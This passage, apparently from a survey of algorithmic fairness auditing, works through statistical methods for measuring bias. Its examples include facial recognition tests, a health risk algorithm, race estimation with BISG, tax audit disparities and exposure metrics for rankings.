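The laboratory and researchers at the University of Cambridge disagreed about whether the rate of correct identifications differed significantly between groups. The Cambridge team sent 188 actors past police cameras and found that the system was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants, and Essex police suspended its use, as Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The laboratory found a similar pattern, in which the system correctly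 identified 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men, but the differences across all six groups were not statistically significant.

That test may not have been sensitive enough. The difference between these two groups is about three standard errors, which remains significant at the 5% level after correcting for the 15 possible pairs of groups. But more Black volunteers attended on the day with the best results, so the location or lighting may explain part of the gap. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the force's decision to keep the threshold at 55. The force's adviser calculated that lowering it to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alerts by 0.23.

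It is also unclear whom this gap harms. In *Gender Shades*, better accuracy benefited the group that received it. Here it makes a Black man on the watchlist more likely to be stopped than a white man on the same list.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and selects the same share of each race and of each sex:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Selection rate |
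|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| White applicants | 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | |

The impact ratio is 1.0 for race and for sex, but 30/70, or 0.43, between groups that combine race and sex. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

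In the police data, the average for Black people hid a large difference between women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software had a false positive rate of 5.5% for Black people, about twice the overall rate of 2.7%. But the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so an auditor who looked only at race would wrongly conclude that Black men faced a high risk.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no traits, an auditor can require a yes, require a no or ignore each trait, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, groups. Kearns and colleagues limit the unfairness to any group g by requiring

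P(g) × |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

where P(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. For Black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × |0.5 − 0.3|, or 0.05. Multiplying by the group's share keeps tiny groups with noisy rates from dominating the audit, but it also permits very bad treatment of a small group. A group that makes up 1% of applicants could have a selection rate of zero and score only 0.005.

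They also proved that finding a group that breaks the limit is equivalent to a prediction problem called weak agnostic learning, in which the auditor tries to predict the decisions from the protected traits alone. In the example, guessing from race alone or sex alone is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The rule "selected, unless a Black woman" is right 60% of the time, which reveals the problem. No fast method is guaranteed to find such a rule in every case, but ordinary machine learning models often succeed. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for reducing bias satisfied fairness limits on single traits but often violated them for combinations of traits.

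### Noise in small groups

Dividing people into more groups makes each group smaller and its measured error rate noisier. Suppose a program's true error rate is exactly 10% in every group, and an auditor tests 50 people from each of five groups. Each observed error rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. The observed gap between the best and worst groups will average about 10 points, even though there is no true gap. With 20 groups of 50 people, it will average about 16.

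Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that several common measures of spread are too high for this reason. The variance between groups has a simple correction, which *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces to the statistician William Cochran in 1954:

Corrected variance = max(0, V − (s₁² + … + s_K²)/K)

Here V is the variance of the observed rates across K groups, calculated with K − 1 in the denominator, and s₁ to s_K are the groups' standard errors. The second term is the variance that noise alone would produce on average. Subtracting it can give a negative number, which the formula replaces with zero.

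Applied to the six combinations of race and sex in the police tests, the formula gives these results, in squared percentage points:

| Test | Observed variance | Noise | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, correct matches at 0.90 | 31.97 | 3.00 | 28.97 |
| Corsight, correct matches at 55 | 8.65 | 4.84 | 3.81 |
| Corsight, false alerts at 55 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0 |

Almost all the spread in Cognitec's results is real, while noise accounts for more than half of the spread in Corsight's correct matches. The zero for false alerts means the test cannot distinguish the gap from noise. It is not evidence of equality, particularly because a group with no false alerts gets a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty in its rate.

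An auditor can work out in advance how many people a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Telling 10% from 5% takes about 430 people per group. Telling two false alerts per 1,000 from one takes about 23,500, and the police tests had 60 Black women. Filming the same people repeatedly helps only a little, because a person whom the software confuses with someone else once is likely to have the same trouble again.

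### Balanced or representative test sets

By the sample-size formula, testing whether software treats groups differently takes fewer people with a balanced test set than with a random sample. If a group makes up 5% of users, an auditor would have to test about 8,600 randomly chosen users to include 430 of its members. A balanced set with 430 people from each of four groups needs only about 1,720 people in total.

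A balanced set gives wrong estimates of other things, such as how many errors the software will make in use and who will suffer from them. To estimate these, the auditor must weight each group by its share of the people who will encounter the system. The National Physical Laboratory did this for Cognitec at a threshold of 0.70, for searches in which the person was not in the database.

| Mix of people searched for | Searches with a false positive | Black women's share of top false matches | White men's share |
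|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 34% | 37% | 4% |
| Census of England and Wales | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| Arrests | 13% | 9% | 29% |

The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. That is true of the totals, but Black women still account for a disproportionate share of the false matches. They make up about 1% of the arrests in these six groups and 9% of the false matches, while white men make up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false matches.

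Even the last row is only partly realistic, because the database still contained equal numbers from each group. False matches usually link people of the same race and sex. In a database of the same size that had the same demographic mix as arrests, the software would compare a Black woman with about 1,800 photos of Black women and a white man with about 125,000 photos of white men, instead of 30,000 each. The gap in false positive rates would probably narrow. But the real database has more than 19 million photos, which would raise the rates for everyone.

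Weighting also cannot correct for test subjects who are not typical of their group. The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and the faces in *Gender Shades* belonged to politicians posing for official portraits. If the software works better on such faces than on faces in ordinary street footage, the rates will be too low whatever weights the auditor uses. An auditor who publishes the rate and the number of people tested for each group at least lets a police force or company redo the calculation for its own population.

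## Biased labels and missing group data, 2009 to 2026

An audit of a large, well-chosen test population can still go wrong if the label measures the wrong thing or if nobody recorded each person's group, and switching to another metric fixes neither problem.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to pick patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained a widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outside auditors, they also had the algorithm's inputs, its label and the patients' later medical records. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors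 to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the patient's medical costs in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of illnesses, so scores that were calibrated for cost were badly miscalibrated for illness. Poverty, distrust of doctors or the way doctors treated Black patients may explain the lower costs.

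Demographic parity would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but about 18% of those above the 97th percentile. White patients were selected at about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients, and this impact ratio would have led the four-fifths rule to flag the algorithm for disadvantaging white patients.

To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, each with a different label.

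| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the patients who would get help automatically, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The larger change in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used the patients' actual later health, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the first result is the better guide to what a new label can do.

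The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it tried a label that combined cost with health, Black patients' excess of chronic conditions over white patients with the same scores fell by 84%. Some of that drop was expected, since the test measured health and the new label included it. The count of conditions is also imperfect because people who make fewer doctor visits get fewer diagnoses, so the true gap in illness may be wider than the recorded one.

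### Whether a number measures the concept it names

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied a test from the social sciences to such errors. They distinguish a construct, such as a patient's need for care, from the numbers used to stand for it, such as costs. The first check is reliability. A measure should give similar results when what it measures has not changed. One New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe that the teacher's effectiveness changed that much.

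The second check is construct validity, which has seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? |
| Content validity | Do they cover everything relevant to the construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with measures already shown to be sound? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they accidentally capture some other construct? |
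| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that did not go into them? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what researchers expect to be true of the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use them? |

Health costs are a flawed measure of need, although they look plausible because sicker people do cost more. They lack content validity because they also reflect access to care, and predictive validity because Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. Agreement with other measures can be misleading, because risk scores trained on arrests will agree with one another even if all of them are poor measures of crime.

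Validity is a matter of degree, so the test gives an auditor questions to investigate but no pass mark. Some answers also depend on what the auditor already knows. Jacobs and Wallach treat an 18% Black share of the patients selected as suspiciously low because Black Americans are known to have worse health on average. An auditor who didn't know that might have thought the share was high. Researchers have since asked the same questions about newer systems, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to language models used as judges.

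### Arrests in place of crimes

Scores such as COMPAS predict rearrest, but courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a new crime, and not every crime leads to an arrest. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. Limited evidence suggests that unequal policing affects arrests for violent crime much less.

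A biased label can make an unfair system pass equalized odds. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a new crime. Police arrest all 400 offenders in group A but only 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| Rearrested and rated high risk | 320 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Not rearrested | 600 | 800 |
| Not rearrested but rated high risk | 120 (20%) | 160 (20%) |

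With rearrest as the label, both error rates are equal and the system passes. But 200 of the 800 people in B without an arrest are offenders whom the police missed, and the result for actual crimes depends on how many of them the system rated high risk:

- If it rated 40 of them high risk, the system caught 80% of offenders in A and only 50% in B, so an offender from A was far more likely to face detention.
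- If it rated 160 of them high risk, it caught 80% of offenders in both groups. But it also wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless people in A and nobody harmless in B.

No number in between makes both rates equal, because equal true positive rates require 160 and equal false positive rates require 40.

Auditors can just as easily make the reverse error. A system that rated 80% of offenders and 20% of harmless people in each group as high risk would satisfy equalized odds. But if an auditor used arrests to measure offending, the false positive rate would be 20% for A and 35% for B. The auditor would conclude that the system was biased against B, the group whose offenders the police arrested less often.

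Nobody knows how many crimes go undetected, so Fogliato and colleagues work out what would follow from different assumptions. Let α be the share of a group who reoffended without being caught. Some of these people had high scores and some had low ones, and each possible split gives different true error rates. The true false positive rate, for example, must lie between

(FP/n − α) / (FP/n + TN/n − α) and (FP/n) / (FP/n + TN/n − α)

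where n is the size of the group. The lower limit applies if all the hidden offenders had high scores, and the upper limit if none did.

The method can test whether the gaps in COMPAS's error rates would disappear if Black and white defendants actually reoffended equally often. If the figures for Black defendants are correct, equal reoffending would require α to be 0.12 for white defendants. On ProPublica's counts, the true false positive rate for white defendants would then be between 5% and 29%, still below the 45% for Black defendants. Their false negative rate would be between 37% and 60%, still above the 28% for Black defendants. So if the recorded base rates differ only because white offenders were missed, that difference cannot fully explain the gaps. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume arrest records are accurate for Black defendants, but their method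 also works without that assumption.

### Labels that exist only for some people

A bank can learn whether an applicant will repay a loan only by granting it, and a court can learn whether a defendant stays out of trouble only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 600 applicants from each of two groups would repay a loan. A bank has already lent to 500 of them in group A and 200 in group B. Of these applicants, a new model approves 90% of those who got loans before and 30% of those who didn't. An audit based on past loans would report a true positive rate of 90% for both groups. The real rates are 80% for A (480 of 600) and 50% for B (300 of 600). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have found real cases where tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the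 fairness of credit models for applicants as a whole.

Demographic parity avoids the problem, but it cannot show whether the bank turned away people who would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes another approach, predicting the missing labels with a model. The predictions will be wrong if rejected applicants differ from approved ones in ways the data don't show.

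An auditor can instead report a range. If a bank approves 70 of 100 applicants and 63 repay, then between 63 and 93 of the 100 would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses methods for calculating such bounds under different assumptions about how the earlier decisions were made. Making some decisions at random is the most reliable solution, but few banks will lend to random applicants and few judges will release random defendants.

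### Estimating race from a name and address

Metrics that compare groups also require knowing who belongs to each group. American lenders must not discriminate by race, but they generally may not ask applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) traces to work by Elliott and colleagues in 2009. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, described its own version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

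BISG combines two census tables, one on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood and one on the surnames of each race:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The calculation has four steps:

1. Find each race's share of the population where the person lives.
2. Find how common the surname is within each race.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each race.
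4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The example below uses an invented surname and the real make-up of a census tract in Autauga County, Alabama, as given in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018).

| Race | Share of tract | People with the surname, per 100,000 | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
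| White | 0.86 | 10 | 8.6 | 48% |
| Black | 0.10 | 90 | 9.0 | 50% |
| Hispanic | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |

The address alone gives a 10% chance that this person is Black, and the surname raises it to 50%. In a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white, the same surname would give a 90% chance.

The method assumes, not quite correctly, that people of the same race have the same mix of surnames wherever they live. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) corrects for this with voter files that show which surnames occur where. The census also often undercounts minorities and leaves many of their rarer surnames out of its tables, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). Researchers still rely on the method. *Statistical Assessments of Representational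 Reforms* (2026) uses it to study Los Angeles because California does not record voters' race.

### How thresholds exaggerate a gap

Even correct probabilities of race can lead to a wrong estimate of disparity. Many analysts assign a person to a race when the probability passes a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and then compare the groups as if each person's race were known.

Chen and colleagues show the effect with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who sees only addresses assigns each person to the group that makes up more than 50% of their neighbourhood, so everyone in the rich neighbourhood is counted as A and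 everyone in the poor one as B. The measured gap is 100 points, because the analyst misclassifies exactly the members of B who got loans and the members of A who didn't.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting each applicant across the groups instead of assigning them to one. Each applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points here, but only because the lender treats neighbours of different races alike. In their second example, the lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points, but the threshold method gives 46 and the weighted method gives 18. If the lender favoured A among neighbours, the weighted gap would be too small, and an auditor could miss part of the discrimination they most want to find.

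On about 17 million mortgage applications in which applicants had reported their race, classifying people by a probability threshold overstated the racial gaps, while weighting them by probability understated the gaps. A 50% threshold left 6.5% of applicants unclassified, and a 90% threshold left 63% unclassified. These errors can be expensive. The regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that such estimates overstate disparities.

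*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) offers a third method, which assumes that a surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded traits. That assumption may be reasonable for an automated system that ignores names, but it is a poor one for an employer who reads them, as the experiments with names on résumés showed.

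### Racial gaps in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated race for about 148 million tax returns for 2014 with a version of BISG that also uses first names. They calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways that tend to err in opposite directions.

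The first, the weighted method, underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second fits a straight line to audit rates and estimated probabilities and takes its slope as the gap. It overestimates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. This could happen if people with distinctively Black names tend to be poorer and the IRS audits poorer people more. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

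Elzayn and colleagues checked the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters state their race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole. Without such a check, the bounds may not contain the true gap, as in the second lending example, where the weighted gap is 18 points, the slope gives 115, and the true gap is 10.

The weighted method gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points between the audit rates of Black taxpayers and other taxpayers, and the slope gave a gap of 1.34 points. The IRS audited only about 0.5% of all returns at the time, so Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers.

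The IRS has a selective labels problem because it learns about unpaid tax only through audits. But it audits some returns at random for research, and nearly 72,000 of these audits showed how much tax people of each race had underreported. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers more often. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which 1.45% of claimants to audit, the same share the IRS actually audited.

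| How claimants are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

As in the health study, the choice of label caused the result. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, which inflated their credits. The people who hid the most business income, and so owed the most, were disproportionately non-Black.

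The IRS keeps its selection method secret, so the simulation cannot prove that the agency's choice of target caused the gap. The evidence is still strong, because the IRS publicly states that its main programme for these audits targets wrongly claimed credits, and a model with the same target nearly reproduced the actual audit rates. Changing the target would cost more, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants.

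### Measuring gaps without revealing anyone's race

People who never disclosed their race may object to a company or agency guessing it. The guess may be wrong, the categories may not fit them, and a leaked list would help anyone who wanted to discriminate. The usual reply is that an auditor needs only group totals and can keep individual estimates away from the people who make decisions. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched names to voter records in a separate, closed system and gave the other researchers anonymized results. The study also shows why measuring matters, since the gap arose even though the IRS did not use race.

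*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) builds on BISG to measure bias while protecting the privacy of an online platform's members.

Secure computation lets two organizations add up data that neither can read. Suppose a person's code is 1 if they belong to group B and 0 if they don't. Software splits a code of 1 into two random-looking numbers that add up to 1, such as 37 and −36, and sends one to each organization. Each organization adds up its numbers for everyone the system selected, and the sum of the two totals is the number of selected people from B. This also works for BISG probabilities, because the weighted method needs only sums.

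Totals can still reveal which group a person belongs to. If the count for group B rises by one after a new person joins, that person belongs to B. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published total, so that no one person's data noticeably changes the result. Noise that typically changes a count by about 3 people shifts the selection rate by about 0.3 percentage points for a group with 1,000 applicants, but by about 30 points for a group with 10. The noise that protects members of small groups therefore also makes discrimination against those groups harder to detect.

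## Metrics for rankings and recommendations, 2017 to 2026

Search engines, job sites and feeds rank people or items, so metrics designed for yes-or-no decisions fit them poorly. Readers look mostly at the top of a list, so second place is worth far more than twentieth, and moving one person up moves someone else down. Rankings also affect both providers, such as job applicants, sellers and musicians, who want to be found, and users, who want a useful list.

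In an example adapted from *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), a recruiting site lists six applicants. Each applicant's score is the share of employers who would find that applicant suitable.

| Rank | Group | Score | Exposure | B's share of the list so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0% |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 4 | B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 25% |
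| 5 | B | 0.78 | 0.39 | 40% |
| 6 | B | 0.77 | 0.36 | 50% |

An auditor who counts the top three as selected gets an impact ratio of 0. The ratio rises to 0.67 if the top five count as selected and to 1.0 if all six do. No cutoff is clearly right, since some employers read one name and others read the whole list.

Measuring exposure, the attention that a place in the list is likely to attract, avoids the need to choose a cutoff. The table uses the common assumption that exposure equals 1/log₂(1 + rank). Average exposure is 0.71 for members of A and 0.39 for members of B, a ratio of 0.55, although their average scores of 0.81 and 0.78 differ by less than 4%.

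### Group shares near the top

One family of metrics checks a group's share of the list at several depths. The psychologist Marshall Jones had suggested something similar for tests in 1973, comparing a group's share of the top n scorers with its share of the top n performers. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, gave computer science its first formal version, according to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021). Their normalized discounted difference is

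rND = (1/Z) × Σ |share of the top i − share of the whole list| / log₂ i

The sum runs over i = 10, 20, 30 and so on, and the logarithm gives the most weight to gaps near the top. Dividing by Z, the largest value the sum can take, puts the score between 0 (fairest) and 1 (least fair). The example's six applicants are too few for these cutoffs, but with a check at every rank and log₂(1 + i) in the formula, it scores 1. A list with all of B on top would also score 1, because the score doesn't depend on which group is ahead.

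A second version, rKL, replaces the difference in shares with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P × ln(P/Q), where P is each group's share of the top i and Q is its share of the whole list. It works with more than two groups. Yang and Stoyanovich computed both metrics on ProPublica's data, ranking defendants by their number of earlier arrests. With race as the protected trait, rND was 0.23 and rKL was 0.04. Both metrics run from 0 to 1, so an auditor who reads them as grades could call the same ranking noticeably unfair by rND or almost fair by rKL.

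*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) uses a significance test instead. It calculates the probability that a group would get that few or fewer of the top k places if each place were filled at random, with probability p of going to that group. The list fails if the result is α or less for any k. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the six-person list passes, because the chance of having nobody from B in the top three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If someone from A had also held fourth place, the chance would have been 6.25% and the list would have failed.

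The list therefore passes this test despite getting the worst possible rND, because six places are too few to rule out chance. But a pass offers little reassurance if the site shows the same order to thousands of employers, since the same gap in exposure recurs each time.

The test's result also depends on how far down the list it goes. On the German job site XING, women held 10% of the top ten places in a search for economists but 27% of the top 40. Checking many depths raises the risk of false alarms, so Zehlike and colleagues lower α at each depth. For a list of 100 with p = 0.5, an overall α of 0.1 requires an α of about 0.02 at each depth.

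Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, described the metrics that LinkedIn used for its recruiter search. Skew is the logarithm of a group's share of the top k divided by the share it should have:

Skew at k = ln(actual share / desired share)

If B should have half the places, its skew is ln(0.25/0.5), or −0.69, in the top four and 0 in the top six. In the top three, its skew is undefined because B has no places there and zero has no logarithm. A negative skew means that a group has less than its intended share, but the auditor needs a separate figure for each group and each k.

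LinkedIn's summary metric, NDKL, averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the desired shares over every depth, with more weight near the top. The example scores 0.47. A list that alternates between A and B still scores 0.22, because one person in first place can't match a 50/50 target. An auditor should therefore compare a short list's NDKL with the lowest value possible for that list, not with zero.

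### Exposure in proportion to merit

The metrics based on group shares ignore how suitable the applicants are. Singh and Joachims proposed that a group's average exposure should be proportional to its average merit, here the average score. Their ratio for the example is

(0.71 / 0.81) / (0.39 / 0.78) = 1.75

so A gets 75% more exposure per unit of merit than B. A related ratio uses expected clicks, which are exposure times score, in place of exposure, and comes to 1.82. Singh and Joachims called the two ratios disparate treatment and disparate impact, but neither matches the legal concept of that name.

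No fixed order of these six people can make the ratio equal 1. Whichever group holds first place gets more exposure, even if its other two members come last. The most even order still gives one group only 0.90 times the average exposure of the other. But the site can make exposure proportional to merit on average by putting A on top in 53% of searches and B on top in the other 47%. Singh and Joachims use linear programming to find the mix of orders that is most useful to employers while meeting the chosen fairness condition.

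Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, applied the same principle to individuals. Over a series of rankings, each person's share of all the attention should equal their share of all the merit:

Unfairness = Σ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

where Aᵢ is person i's total attention and Rᵢ their total merit, after scaling both to add up to 1 in each ranking. In the example, the first applicant gets 30% of the attention with 17% of the merit. The third applicant, also from A, gets 15% of the attention with 17% of the merit. A comparison of group averages would miss that this member of the favoured group loses out too.

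Biega and colleagues tested the idea on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as merit. When a site repeated the same order, unfairness grew steadily. When it moved neglected listings up, unfairness stayed low, and in some tests it fell almost to zero each time the site finished giving every listing a turn at the top. However, attention from one search may be a poor substitute for attention from another. For example, a site could make up for a plumber's low exposure by showing the plumber to people who need an electrician.

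The result also depends on where the merit scores come from. Biega and colleagues use the system's own predictions. Suppose a faulty model had given the members of B scores of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38 instead of their true ones. The list's order would not change, but B would appear to get 14% more exposure per unit of merit than A. The metric would then hide the harm from the model's mistake, much as using cost to measure illness hid how sick patients were in the hospital algorithm.

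Even with correct scores, auditors can measure departures from proportionality in several ways. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) lists three. One squares the difference between two items' exposure-to-merit ratios, (θ₁/ρ₁ − θ₂/ρ₂)², where θ is exposure and ρ is merit. Another avoids division and uses (θ₁ρ₂ − θ₂ρ₁)². Both are zero when exposure is proportional to merit, but otherwise they can give very different results. For an item with exposure 0.5 and merit 0.8 and another with exposure 0.1 and merit 0.01, the first formula gives 88 and the second gives 0.006. A few nearly irrelevant items can therefore dominate the first measure.

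### Models of attention

Every exposure metric is based on an assumption about how people read lists. The simplest alternative to the logarithmic formula is to assume that a fixed share of readers continue from each place to the next. The ratio of B's average exposure to A's in the six-person list then depends on that share.

| Assumption about readers | B's exposure divided by A's |
|---|---|
| All look only at first place | 0 |
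| 50% go on from each place | 0.13 |
| 80% go on from each place | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic formula | 0.55 |
| 90% go on from each place | 0.73 |
| All read the whole list | 1.00 |

In a cascade model, readers also stop when they find what they want. If 40% stop at each applicant for that reason and 90% of the rest continue to the next one, the ratio is only 0.16. Small changes to the formula also affect the ratio. It falls from 0.55 to 0.50 with a logarithmic formula, listed in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020), that gives first and second place equal exposure.

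A site can estimate the real pattern of attention by moving items around and recording clicks, but an outside auditor usually has to assume a model based on position. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually prominent items draw more attention than such models predict. An auditor without click data should at least report the result under several models.

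### Expected exposure over repeated searches

A ranking must put one item first even when two are equally relevant. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) therefore judge a system by the average exposure each item gets when people repeat the same search. Equally relevant items should have equal averages. Because each search has its own target exposure, a site can't make up for showing a plumber too rarely in searches for plumbers by showing that plumber to people who need an electrician.

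The target comes from an ideal system that always puts more relevant items first and shuffles those of equal relevance. The loss is

Σ (εᵢ − εᵢ*)² = Σ εᵢ² − 2 Σ εᵢεᵢ* + Σ (εᵢ*)²

where εᵢ is item i's average exposure and εᵢ* its target. The first term on the right measures how unevenly the system distributes exposure. The second measures how much exposure goes to relevant items, and the third is fixed for a given search.

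Suppose half of the readers at each position continue to the next, so exposure falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and so on. If all six applicants count as equally relevant, each has a target exposure of 0.33.

| How the site orders the list | Loss |
|---|---|
| Always the original order | 0.69 |
| A on top half the time, B on top half the time | 0.18 |
| Random order each time | 0 |

The second method gives both groups equal exposure, but each group's first member still gets more exposure than its third. If instead every score counts as a separate grade of relevance, the original order is the target and its loss is 0. The metric then penalizes a site for turning ties into large gaps in exposure, but not for doing the same with a difference of 0.01. Someone therefore has to decide whether scores such as 0.82 and 0.77 are different enough to count as separate grades.

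Randomizing a ranking also makes it less useful when the items differ in quality. Diaz and colleagues compared two ways of shuffling results from search and film recommendation systems, one that favoured items with high scores and one that swapped items regardless of score. At the same level of inequality in exposure, the first method gave relevant items more of the exposure. A metric computed on the original fixed rankings could not show this difference.

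### Pairwise accuracy

Exposure metrics need merit scores for everything on the list, which a site with millions of items seldom has. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, rely on users' clicks. When a user clicks one item and not another, the ranking is right about that pair if it placed the clicked item higher. Pairwise accuracy for group g is

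P(clicked item ranks above unclicked item | clicked item belongs to g)

Suppose an employer picks one of the six applicants, and each is equally likely to be the choice.

| Compared with | Accuracy when the employer picks from A | Accuracy when the employer picks from B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 80% | 20% |
| Others in the same group | 50% | 50% |
| The other group | 100% | 0% |

The last row matters most, because it shows that an employer who prefers someone from B always finds them below everyone from A.

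Ordinary click records would bias the measurement, since people click what they see first. Beutel and colleagues at Google therefore ran a small experiment on a large recommender in daily use. For some searches, the system chose two relevant items at random and put them in second and third place in random order. The researchers then checked whether the ranking model would have placed the item the user clicked above the other.

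They compared a sensitive subgroup, about 0.2% of all items, with everything else. They also retrained the model with a penalty for predicting clicks better for one group than for the other.

| Accuracy advantage of other items over the subgroup | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
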